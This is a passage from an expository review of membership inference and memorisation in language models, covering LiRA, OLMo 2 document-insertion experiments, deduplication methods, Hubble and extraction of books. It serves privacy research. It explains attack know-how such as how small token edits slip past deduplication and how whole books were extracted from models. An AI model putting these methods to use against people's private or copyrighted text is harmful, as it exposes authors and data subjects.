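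For both the 44M model and the 140M model on the larger set, the AUC rose with extra epochs, but the TPR at very low false-positive rates was sometimes lower after later epochs than after earlier ones. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between runs are again responsible. An auditor who looked only at the attack's most confident predictions could therefore miss a large rise in overall exposure.

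### Decisions that change with the training seed

The average results were very stable across the 127 copies of the 302M model, but decisions about individual texts were not. All the copies trained on the same texts, and Hayes and colleagues attacked them with the same 128 reference models. The copies differed only in the random seed that set the order of the texts.

They measured instability with a flip rate, the chance that the attack reaches different decisions about a text on two randomly chosen copies. If it flags the text on a share $\theta$ of all possible copies, then

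$$\text{flip rate} = 2\,\theta\,(1-\theta).$$

The flip rate is 0.18 for a text that the attack flags on 90% of copies, and 0.5, the maximum, for one it flags on half of them. The researchers counted a decision as equivalent to a coin flip if the attack flagged the text on between 52 and 75 of the 127 copies, since 127 flips of a fair coin would usually give a number of heads in that range.

At a 2% false-positive rate, decisions about 18.4% of members met this definition, compared with about 0.03% of non-members. Among the members that the attack correctly flagged on a typical copy, about a third were coin-flip cases at a 1% false-positive rate, and 15.4% were at a 0.1% rate. Discounting all these coin-flip detections, at every threshold, would lower the AUC from 0.752 to 0.693.

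The order of training probably causes part of this. In the compute-optimal 140M model, texts from most of the training run were hard to classify, while those from near the end were noticeably easier. This agrees with the fading traces that Lesci and colleagues measured in Pythia. A text that comes late in one run may come early in another, which leaves more training after it to weaken its trace.

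The attack's decisions were also less stable on the larger model. At a 1% false-positive rate, 12.6% of members were coin-flip cases in the 302M model, compared with 5.0% in the 140M model. Some of this increase may be because the attack succeeds more often on the larger model. It flags few members of the smaller model on any copy, so most of its decisions there are "non-member" every time and rarely flip.

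Hayes and colleagues seem to understate the evidence from a correct accusation in a coin-flip case, which they argue is a lucky hit, about as informative as a coin toss. Suppose an attack flags a certain text on half of the model copies trained on it, but on only 1% of copies that were not. The attack often misses this text when it is a member, but a flag is still strong evidence of membership because it is 50 times as likely if the text was in the training data.

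The 302M results suggest that many cases are of this kind. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a TPR of 18.1% at a 1% false-positive rate means that about 95% of flagged texts are members. If non-members also flipped often, that average could hide many texts for which a flag means little, but only about 0.04% of non-members had a flip rate of 0.4 or more at that threshold. (Nobody can observe the same text as both a member and a non-member in this test, since the training set never changes, so the comparison is between groups.)

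Instability is a bigger problem for claims that a text is safe. If the attack fails to flag someone's letter in one copy of a model, it might well succeed on another copy trained on the same data in a different order, so a developer who retrained the model would have to repeat the test. The results also weaken any claim that a particular text is inherently easy to detect, unless the researcher has tested it on several training runs.

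### Easy to identify but hard to extract

Researchers often treat membership inference and extraction as two signs of the same memorisation. Hayes and colleagues tested this on the compute-optimal 140M model, using the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance, because half the texts in the pool were members. That is still not very precise for the texts the attack scored highest.

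For each of these texts, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.0067, for a member, so someone sampling continuations would get that passage about once in 150 tries. For most of the texts, the probability was below about $10^{-44}$, so no realistic number of tries would be likely to produce the exact continuation.

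The two attacks measure different things. Extraction requires a high probability for the whole passage. A probability of 1% over 50 tokens means an average loss of 0.09 per token. Over the same length, a probability of $10^{-44}$ means an average loss of about 2, which is ordinary for text that a model was not trained on.

Membership inference needs only a small difference between a passage's loss and what the reference models predict. Suppose training on a passage lowers its average loss per token from 2.05 to 2.00. LiRA can detect this change if the reference models' losses barely vary. Over 50 tokens, the change makes the passage about 12 times as likely, but its probability started near $10^{-45}$ and is still practically zero.

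This result comes from a small model that trained on its data once. The two risks can still be related, since a text that a model can recite is usually also easy to identify. But in this model, a high LiRA score gives little reason to think anyone could recover the text. Texts that are easy to identify do share some features with those that earlier research found easy to extract. In the same model, they tended to be longer than texts on which LiRA confidently gave the wrong answer, and they contained more distinctive words and more tokens outside the model's vocabulary.

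### From one billion parameters to frontier models

LiRA's success means that near-chance results from simpler attacks don't show that a model has kept no trace of its training texts. The closest Pythia comparison is the 12-billion-parameter model, which was also close to compute-optimal. On the whole Pile, the StableLM attack reached an AUC of 0.558, about what LiRA achieved with a single pair of reference models, and LiRA improved considerably with more reference models. The match may be a coincidence, since the data and text lengths differ, but it suggests that poor calibration explains part of the earlier failure.

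Even with better calibration, an attacker with 128 matching reference models had an AUC below 0.7 on every compute-optimal model. Both explanations for the weak early results therefore seem partly right: the simpler attacks missed evidence, and a single pass over a large dataset leaves only a modest amount of it.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve. That is reasonable for attacks that use the same information on the same models, but LiRA uses only a single average loss, so it discards any evidence in the pattern of losses across tokens or in the model's parameters. Banaei and colleagues also exceeded 0.7 with an exact reference model, so 0.7 is not a ceiling for language models in general.

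Applying these results to the largest current models requires several guesses. Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which should weaken the trace that an average training example leaves. They may also repeat their best data, and the experiments with extra epochs suggest that repetition can easily outweigh the protection a larger dataset gives. The largest models also have hundreds of times as many parameters as those tested. The fixed-data results imply that this growth helps the attacker when nothing else changes, but the compute-optimal results are too uneven to extrapolate reliably.

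Running LiRA at that scale would take a very large amount of computation. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training one reference model to match Llama 3 8B would take about 5,800 times as much as training the largest model in these experiments. The attacker would need many such reference models and a large sample of text from the same sources as Meta's training data.

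## How much trace does a single document leave in a realistic training run?

To avoid the expense of training a model from scratch, Banaei and colleagues re-ran only the last part of training for OLMo 2 1B, a released model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 first trained it on 4 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called mid-training. AI2 ran this second stage three times with the data in different orders, according to its *OLMo* code repository. The run with random seed 42 became the finished model, and AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* describes the other two as exploratory.

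### Swapping documents into an official run

AI2 published the data, settings and checkpoints for these runs, so Banaei and colleagues could start from the same checkpoint and feed in the same data in the same order. They replaced only 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with their own documents. AI2's seed-42 run serves as the counterfactual, the same model trained without those documents.

They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training. They chose which one to insert by coin flip and held out the other. Members and non-members therefore differ systematically only in whether the model trained on them, which rules out the problems with dates and duplicates that undermined earlier benchmarks.

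The main results come from 4,832 of these pairs, in which the inserted document appeared once and neither document was already in the training data. To check for overlap, Banaei and colleagues searched all of AI2's training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 candidates. Most of the other pairs tested repeated insertion or edited versions of familiar Wikipedia pages.

### The average effect

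They calculated each document's gain, which is how much lower its loss was under the new model than under AI2's. Across all pairs, the inserted document's gain exceeded the held-out document's by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.0004. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs.

A fall of 0.0221 nats means that the model gives each token in the document a probability about 2.2% higher on average. A token with a probability of 10% would rise to 10.22%. These small changes multiply, making a 1,000-token document about 4 billion times as likely as before. But a document's total probability also changes for reasons other than training on it, often by a similar factor, so even an increase this large may not show that the document was in the training data.

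The effect, 0.032 bits per token, is large compared with the capacity figures of Morris and colleagues. A model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter and trains on 4,000 tokens per parameter can memorise only about 0.0009 bits per token on average. The two figures are compatible because mid-training comes last. If all 50 billion mid-training tokens left a trace this strong, they would take up about 1.6 billion bits, nearly half the capacity of a billion-parameter model. The average text from the much longer first stage must have left a far weaker trace, so the 0.0221 figure shouldn't be applied to it.

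### Why comparing two models can mislead

The held-out documents also became easier to predict, although neither model had trained on them. Banaei and colleagues call this domain spillover.

| Source | Tokens inserted | Gain of held-out documents | Extra gain from insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 60.8 million | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| Wikipedia pages | 1.6 million | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.8 million | 0.007 | 0.025 |

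The new model had trained on thousands of extra arXiv papers, which presumably made it better at predicting arXiv papers in general. An inserted paper gained about 0.065 nats per token, but 0.042 of that would have occurred even if the paper hadn't been inserted. If someone compared the two models on a single paper without also checking similar papers known to be non-members, they could easily mistake this general improvement for evidence of membership. Testing more papers doesn't prevent this mistake. When Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 papers that were in neither model's training data with StackExchange non-members, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in over 99.9% of trials.

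Some of the spillover could have a technical cause, since the new run used 16 processors, AI2's used 256, and their software settings differed. But AI2's runs with seeds 42 and 42069 also used different numbers of processors, and their losses on documents absent from both differed by only 0.0001 on average. The source with by far the most inserted text also had the largest shift, but among the smaller sources the shift didn't follow the number of tokens. The inserted text included more tokens from edited Wikipedia pages than from ordinary ones, yet the shift on similar held-out pages was smaller for the edited pages.

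### What an attacker can detect with different references

Banaei and colleagues tested four levels of attacker access. At the first level, the attacker has only the target model. At the second, the attacker also has the published checkpoint from just before mid-training. At the third, the attacker retrains a reference model by following the published recipe. AI2's seed-42069 run stands in for this model because it used the same data in a different order. The fourth level uses the strongest reference, the exact counterfactual, which no real attacker would have.

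With a reference, the basic score is the difference in loss between the two models, as in difficulty calibration. They also tried a standardised version, which divides this difference by its estimated standard error:

$$z = \frac{\bar d}{s / \sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference per token, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference across tokens, and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of tokens, corrected for the similarity of neighbouring ones. A given average difference is therefore stronger evidence if it is consistent across a long document.

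| Reference | AUC, basic score | TPR at 1% FPR, basic | TPR at 1% FPR, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best attack) | 0.566 | 1.6% | – |
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Retrained model | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% |

The retrained model keeps 92% of the exact counterfactual's AUC advantage over chance, because changing the order of the data makes little difference to most documents. A real attacker would probably do worse, since the retrained model used AI2's exact data mixture and many developers don't disclose theirs. The published checkpoint is much less useful because it hasn't trained on any of the mid-training data, so its losses also differ from the target's due to everything else the target learned in that stage.

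Attacks without a reference had AUCs between 0.517 and 0.566. The zlib attack scored 0.517, but it reached 0.63 in *OLMo-Detect* on the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B. That benchmark matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, but not on how hard they were to predict, which may explain part of the higher score. It also included mathematics problems that were unusually easy to detect.

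### Why some documents are easier to detect

The 3.8% figure comes from using one threshold for every type of document. Held-out arXiv papers have the highest scores because of spillover, so they largely determine the threshold that members from every source must exceed. With a separate threshold for each group of documents, the exact counterfactual detects 16.5% of members at a 1% FPR, or 31.4% with the standardised score. To set these thresholds, an attacker would need to know each document's source and have suitable non-members from that source.

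With separate thresholds, the basic score detected 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Training had nearly the same average effect on both (0.025 and 0.023 nats per token), but scores for arXiv papers varied much more, perhaps because the inserted papers helped the model with some topics more than others.

Longer texts make membership easier to detect, but only up to a point. For arXiv papers with at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 when the attack used only the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when it used the first 4,096. Using the rest of each paper added almost nothing, because most of the remaining variation is between papers, and more tokens from the same paper can't average it out.

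Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while keeping the expected share of false identifications to 5%. Half the documents in the pool were members. Using the basic score, they identified none of the 4,832 members. Using the standardised score, they identified about 54, or 1,265 when they screened each group separately.

### More exposures leave a stronger trace

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers between 2 and 32 times.

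| Exposures | Average effect (nats per token) | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.328 | – |
| 32 | 0.726 | 100% |

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, with no sign of levelling off. After 32 exposures, the model gave each token about twice the probability on average. Most members became detectable between four and eight exposures, but the detection rates are rough because, with only about 100 pairs at each level from 2 to 16 exposures and 40 at 32, one or two non-members determined each threshold.

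The papers with four exposures had their copies spread across mid-training. In another 60 pairs, all four copies fell within 1% of the run, and the average effect was similar, at 0.076.

### Early documents fade, but start from a higher peak

At the end of mid-training, documents inserted early had left about as strong a trace as those inserted late, at about 0.018 nats per token. Checkpoints saved during training show that the early documents had a larger peak effect, but the model forgot more of it. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, the effect peaked at 0.084 nats per token, and 21% of that remained at the end. For those inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.022, and 82% remained.

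The learning rate explains this near-tie. It fell steadily to zero during mid-training, so early documents moved the parameters further, but more training remained to overwrite their traces. The true losses are probably somewhat larger than these figures, because the checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart and missed the peaks.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give a formula for this kind of balance. They measured how well finished models predicted their own training batches, depending on when each batch had occurred. The fall in loss on a batch, compared with new text, roughly follows the shape of

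$$c(t)^p\, t^m,$$

where $t$ is the fraction of training completed when the model reached the batch, $c(t)$ is the weight that the batch's update still has in the final parameters, and $p$ and $m$ are fitted constants. A falling learning rate reduces $c(t)$ for late batches, while $t^m$ favours them because less training follows. The two don't generally cancel. In *Hubble* (2025), a family of models built to study memorisation, models that trained on planted texts early remembered them less well than models that trained on them late.

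An early exposure may also fade too far to measure. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch, inserting a single 194-token passage about 2% of the way through training. Fifty updates later, the loss on two such passages was lower by 0.039 and 0.044 nats. By the end of training, they detected no difference for either passage. However, their test could reliably detect only effects above 0.025 nats for one passage and 0.079 for the other, so it could have missed an effect as large as the one in OLMo 2.

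### Most of the effect survives post-training

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it as an assistant. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's full recipe for this further training to both the new model and the counterfactual. The recipe consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

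| After this stage | Average effect | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.0199 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

The final model kept 89% of the average effect and 74% of the AUC advantage over chance. Post-training also changed which documents were easy to detect. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while for arXiv papers it rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. These figures are for an attacker whose reference model went through the same post-training as the target.

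### Thirteen pairs can be enough for a group

A weak signal in each document becomes much clearer when an auditor combines several. If the average difference within pairs is $\delta$ standard deviations from zero, the number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{\delta}\right)^2$$

for a test that detects real training 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With the exact counterfactual, $\delta$ is 0.71 and the test needs 13 pairs. It needs 14 with the retrained reference and 87 with the published checkpoint. The standardised score reduces the first figure to seven.

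These numbers depend on comparing every document with a closely matched one that the developer did not train on. Authors and publishers rarely have such matches, which is the main obstacle for methods that test whole collections.

### What a repeat at several sizes would add

These results all come from one model size and one late training stage. The inserted documents started at the beginning of a 4,096-token window, and Banaei and colleagues scored them in the same windows. Normal training data often isn't aligned this way, so the results probably overstate detection somewhat. Banaei and colleagues inserted all the documents in a single run, so they measured the effect of training on a document alongside thousands of others. A second run might expose different documents, because LiRA's decisions changed from one training seed to another.

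Repeating the experiment on OLMo 2 7B would be the most direct way to study the effect of model size. AI2 trained that model on about 4 trillion tokens and then ran three mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each. The checkpoints and settings are public, so researchers could insert the same pairs into a model with about seven times the parameters and almost the same amount of training data. They would have to compare the result with the one original run that used the same seed, because the released 7B model averages the parameters from all three runs.

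Existing evidence suggests that the trace would be stronger in the 7B model. Lesci and colleagues found stronger traces in larger Pythia models, and could use the 410-million-parameter model to predict how traces in the 12-billion-parameter model changed over training. Bergsma and colleagues found that models of different sizes retained information from their training batches about equally well when trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, and that retention fell as that number rose. The 7B model would have far fewer tokens per parameter than the 1B model.

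A stronger trace might not make individual documents easier to detect, because spillover could also grow and make the scores more variable. The repeat would measure both the trace and the spillover. It could also help explain why, in *OLMo-Detect*, the average AUC of the more effective attacks rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, but only to 0.69 at 32 billion. Size may stop mattering at around 13 billion parameters, but the two largest models also trained on more data, and AI2 merged four mid-training runs to make each of them. Inserting the same documents into single runs at 13 and 32 billion parameters would remove the effect of merging, though not the difference in earlier training data.

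## How do repeated copies, deduplication and fine-tuning change the risk?

Banaei and colleagues inserted documents into OLMo 2's training data and had trouble detecting those inserted once, but easily detected those inserted 32 times. Web text already contains a lot of repetition. News sites republish agency reports, shops generate thousands of pages from one template, and software projects carry the same licences. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, even after C4's creators had removed the simplest duplicates.

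### How developers find duplicates

C4 has about 360 million documents, so a developer can't compare every pair. Lee and colleagues built two tools that avoid this.

The first method finds passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one place. It joins the whole collection into one long sequence, takes the text from each position to the end, and sorts these endings alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The two endings that start with "ana" are next to each other, so a program can find every repeated passage by going down the list once. The method then deletes the repeated passage from one of the documents.

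The second tool, MinHash, compares whole documents by their sets of five-token sequences. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. MinHash estimates it from short fingerprints. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, a pair with similarity $s$ becomes a candidate for closer comparison with probability

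$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}.$$

The chance that the tool flags two documents as a candidate pair is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 0.04% at 0.5. It treats a candidate pair as duplicates if the documents also pass a stricter test of how many tokens differ.

A few small edits can cause deduplication to miss a copy. A notice of 104 tokens contains 100 five-token sequences. Changing four tokens that are far apart changes 20 of those sequences, so the two versions share 80 of the 120 sequences found in either one, a similarity of 0.67. MinHash would detect this pair only about 13% of the time, even though 96% of the tokens are the same.

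*DataComp-LM* (2024) points out that it isn't obvious what should count as a duplicate. Two pages may differ only in their headers, or they may share a block of boilerplate but be mostly original. MinHash is better suited to the first case and exact matching to the second, so some developers use both.

### What happens when developers remove the copies

MinHash identified 3% of the documents in C4 as near-duplicates and 13.6% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Exact matching found 7.2% of C4's tokens and 19.4% of RealNews's in repeated passages.

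Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data. After one epoch of training, the share was 1.9% for the original data, 0.19% with MinHash deduplication and 0.14% with exact deduplication. The models trained on deduplicated data still copied more when the prompt came from a text that had duplicates in the original data, so some repetition had probably survived deduplication.

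Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

That is roughly what one would expect if each copy lowers the loss by a similar amount, as happened in OLMo 2. If each copy lowers the loss on a 50-token passage by 0.015 nats per token, one extra copy makes the passage about 2.1 times as likely, and nine extra copies make it about 850 times as likely.

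Kandpal and colleagues also found that existing detection methods did little better than guessing on passages that appeared only once. Deduplication made the models considerably harder to attack overall, but it barely weakened an attack that used a reference model.

Neither paper shows exactly how much of the effect comes from repetition. Passages that appear many times on the web are often licences, menus and advertisements, which may be easy to memorise for other reasons.

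### Planting copies at random

*Hubble* avoids this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. Its developers trained models in pairs. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats, test questions and other material mixed in. Most of these additional texts were assigned 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, and those with 0 copies serve as non-members. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

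Before planting the texts, the developers deleted 7,540 documents that matched them, so the copy counts should be close to exact. They also trained three smaller-scale models, each with only one group of planted texts (copyright, privacy or test questions). Each behaved like the main model on its own group, so the groups don't seem to have interfered with one another much.

With the number of copies fixed, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the planted texts less on nearly all the tests when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. The developers call this dilution. It could happen because the model has to fit more other text with the same number of parameters, or because about five times as much training comes between one copy and the next, which leaves more time for the effect of each copy to fade. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

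Dilution may help less in practice than it did in *Hubble*, which kept the number of copies constant. A company that collects five times as much web text will probably also collect more copies of a popular song lyric. *Hubble*'s result is more reassuring for a private document that exists in only one place.

Memorisation also depended on when the planted texts appeared in training. The developers trained six models with 1 billion parameters, each with all the planted texts confined to one half or one quarter of the run. The model trained on them only in the first quarter showed no memorisation on the developers' tests at the end of the run, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model whose copies were spread over the whole run. Across checkpoints, memorisation rose while copies were still appearing and declined after the last one.

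*Hubble* therefore recommends putting sensitive data early in training. This requires the developer to know which data is sensitive, in which case they could often leave it out. The tests were also fairly basic, so a stronger attack might have found traces they missed.

### Eight times the parameters, a quarter of the copies

The randomly chosen copies also make *Hubble* a clean test of membership inference. The table gives AUCs for Min-K%++ on the two models trained on 500 billion tokens. The books are little-known works from Project Gutenberg, the biographies are synthetic, and the questions come from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test.

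| Copies | Books, 1B | Books, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Questions, 1B | Questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.545 | 0.509 | 0.571 | 0.522 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.530 | 0.620 | 0.565 | 0.686 | 0.556 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.605 | 0.813 | 0.715 | 0.892 | 0.681 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.825 | 0.987 | 0.947 | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

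The larger model's AUC at 4 copies is close to the smaller model's at 16, and its AUC at 16 is close to the smaller model's at 64. Eight times the parameters thus had about the same effect on AUC as four times the copies. This is only a rule of thumb from two models, but it holds fairly well for all three types of text.

Model size makes the most difference at intermediate numbers of copies. At 16 copies, the larger model's AUC is higher by 0.18 to 0.26. At one copy it is higher by only 0.03 to 0.06, and at 256 copies both models are at or near the maximum. Deduplication therefore lowers the overall risk and also reduces the effect of model size, because it leaves most texts with one copy, where a simple attack works only slightly better on the larger model.

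The figures in the top row are small enough that chance could matter. As a check, the developers ran the same attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on none of the planted texts. Its AUCs should all be 0.5, but they ranged from 0.45 to 0.545 and varied most in the small groups of texts assigned 64 or 256 copies. For the texts assigned one copy, Min-K%++ scored 0.517, 0.500 and 0.510 on this control model. The larger model's scores after training on those texts are 0.03 to 0.07 higher, so it probably retains something from a single copy. The smaller model's scores are not clearly different from the control's.

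The plain loss attack shows a similar pattern. On books with 64 copies, it had an AUC of 0.996 for the larger model and 0.730 for the smaller. At 256 copies, it reached 1.0 for the larger model, but Min-K%++ did not, which surprised the developers. Min-K%++ divides by the spread of the model's predictions, which is tiny for a text the model has memorised, so perhaps a single unexpected token can distort the score even when the rest of the text is perfectly memorised.

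Both models are well past the point where the scaling law of Morris and colleagues predicts that a loss attack will fail. The 1B model was trained on about 22 times the compute-optimal amount of data, and the 8B model on about 4 times. The law does not account for repetition, so its prediction is roughly correct for texts with one copy but badly wrong for texts with 64 copies.

The developers also trained models of about 1 billion parameters with 8, 16 and 32 layers. The deeper ones memorised slightly more, so parameter count isn't the only aspect of size that affects memorisation.

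### What deduplication leaves behind

Altered copies can reinforce one another even when no filter would match them. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested this with copyright traps, which are made-up passages that an author hides in a work to detect later whether a model trained on it. They hid 100 traps of 100 tokens each in 100 old books, with ten versions of each trap, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one epoch.

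| What the model trained on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Changing four tokens in each version made almost no difference to the attack, but it can prevent exact deduplication from removing the copies. If an author replaces one token in every block of 25, no unchanged stretch is longer than 48 tokens, just under the usual deduplication threshold of 50.

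Altered copies also occur without anyone planting them. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated passages they examined in the Pile had at least one other version that differed by four tokens or fewer, and 10% had as many altered copies as exact ones. Studies that count only exact copies will therefore underestimate how often a model trained on such a passage.

Deduplication can also miss quotations. If a thousand essays quote the same 40 words of a novel, the quotation is too short for exact matching and the essays are too different for MinHash. The essays are also legitimate documents that the developer would want to keep.

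These leftovers can also make a text look like training data when it wasn't. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters on news articles, choosing at random which articles each copy trained on. They ran LiRA with a threshold that should have misclassified 1% of non-members. When a model had trained on a near-duplicate of an article but not on the article itself, LiRA classified the article as a member 99.7% of the time.

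Deduplication didn't stop a loss attack from mistaking non-members for members when similar articles remained in the training data. Liu and colleagues removed all articles with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 and trained again. At a threshold meant to misclassify 5% of non-members, the attack misclassified 99% of non-members with a remaining near-duplicate of similarity 0.7 to 0.8, and 92% of those whose near-duplicate had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7. It misclassified non-members without near-duplicates at about the intended rate, so the threshold itself was sound.

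How much this matters depends on how many non-members have near-duplicates in the training data. If that share is $\pi$, then

$$\text{FPR} = (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}_{\text{without}} + \pi\cdot\text{FPR}_{\text{with}}.$$

Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's held-out documents and 14.4% of RealNews's had near-duplicates in the training set. At the rates from the fine-tuned models, these shares would raise a nominal false-positive rate of 1% to 5.5% for C4 and 15% for RealNews. These figures are only illustrative, because a near-duplicate among trillions of pretraining tokens should leave a weaker trace than one in a small fine-tuning set.

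As with the altered texts in Duan and colleagues' test, whether such a result counts as an error depends on the claim. It is an error if someone is trying to prove that a company scraped one particular website. Liu and colleagues show that the exact text leaves its own trace in addition to the trace left by its near-duplicates. On Wikipedia passages, an attack that took the near-duplicates into account could still separate members from non-members almost perfectly. But the attacker has to know that the near-duplicates were in the training data, and outsiders seldom know this.

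When Liu and colleagues replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases, most of the effect disappeared, and the false-positive rate was 10% against a nominal 5%. But removing copies of a text's wording doesn't necessarily protect what it says about someone, because a model can learn the facts from paraphrases. *Hubble* tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies. Given the rest of the original biography, the model chose a missing personal detail from a list correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on the original wording. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the model trained on the originals on the most repeated biographies.

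### Larger models can recite more

Model size affects extraction more visibly than it affects membership inference. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50 tokens. The share of passages completed this way rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

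Larger models are also better at guessing text they have never trained on, so Carlini and colleagues ran a control. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models didn't complete a larger share. Most of GPT-Neo's completions must therefore have come from training on those passages.

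These percentages are poor estimates for ordinary text, because the sample was chosen to include many passages with up to about 900 copies. They also depend on the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450, so an attacker who already has most of a document can extract more of it.

Larger models also recite more of their training data when that data has been deduplicated. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, using prompts and continuations of 32 tokens. The number of sequences that a model could complete rose with size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of these sequences had at least six duplicates in the Pile, and some followed a pattern, such as counting upwards. The share that fitted neither description grew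 from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. Larger models recited more sequences of all three kinds, and the increase was fastest for text that they had rarely trained on.

*CheckMIABench* tested these same models and found no attack that beat chance and no effect of model size. The two results are compatible because the sequences a model can reproduce verbatim are a tiny and unusual part of its training data, and a random sample of a thousand training texts may contain hardly any.

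*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reported extracting large amounts of text from some popular books, both in and out of copyright. For certain books, Llama 3 and later Llama models had memorised about ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimate. The researchers could reconstruct a highly memorised book from one short opening prompt by repeatedly having the model continue its own output. In 2026, *Extracting books from production language models* reported extracting four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

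Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has more than 200 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the average passage should leave almost no trace in the model. A famous novel can leave more of a trace because it exists online in many copies, and reviews, essays and fan sites often quote it.

*Hubble* gives some support to the idea that the number of copies affects memorisation more than a text's popularity does. It inserted equal numbers of passages from popular and unpopular old books into the training data. The smaller model memorised both about equally well, and the larger model memorised the popular ones only slightly better. The comparison stops at 8 billion parameters, so popularity could still matter more in larger models.

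### Why fine-tuning is riskier

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as a company's emails or a hospital's notes. The developer may have only a few million tokens for a model with billions of parameters, and often trains on them several times. Both the small dataset and the repeated training make it easier for an attacker to detect whether a text was used, as Hayes and colleagues' experiments with repeated epochs suggested. Fine-tuning data also comes last, so little or no later training weakens its effect on the model.

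An attacker may also have a good reference model. If the developer started from a public model, the attacker can download it and compare its loss on a text with the fine-tuned model's. The public model should be a better reference than AI2's published checkpoint was for OLMo 2, because a short fine-tuning run changes the model much less in other ways.

Detection can be nearly perfect even without repetition. LiRA's average AUC for a single article was about 0.995 when Liu and colleagues' models had trained on no near-duplicates of it. This AUC measures how well the attack separates models that trained on the article from models that didn't. The AUC fell to 0.87 when they pooled scores from different articles, because some articles are harder to predict than others.

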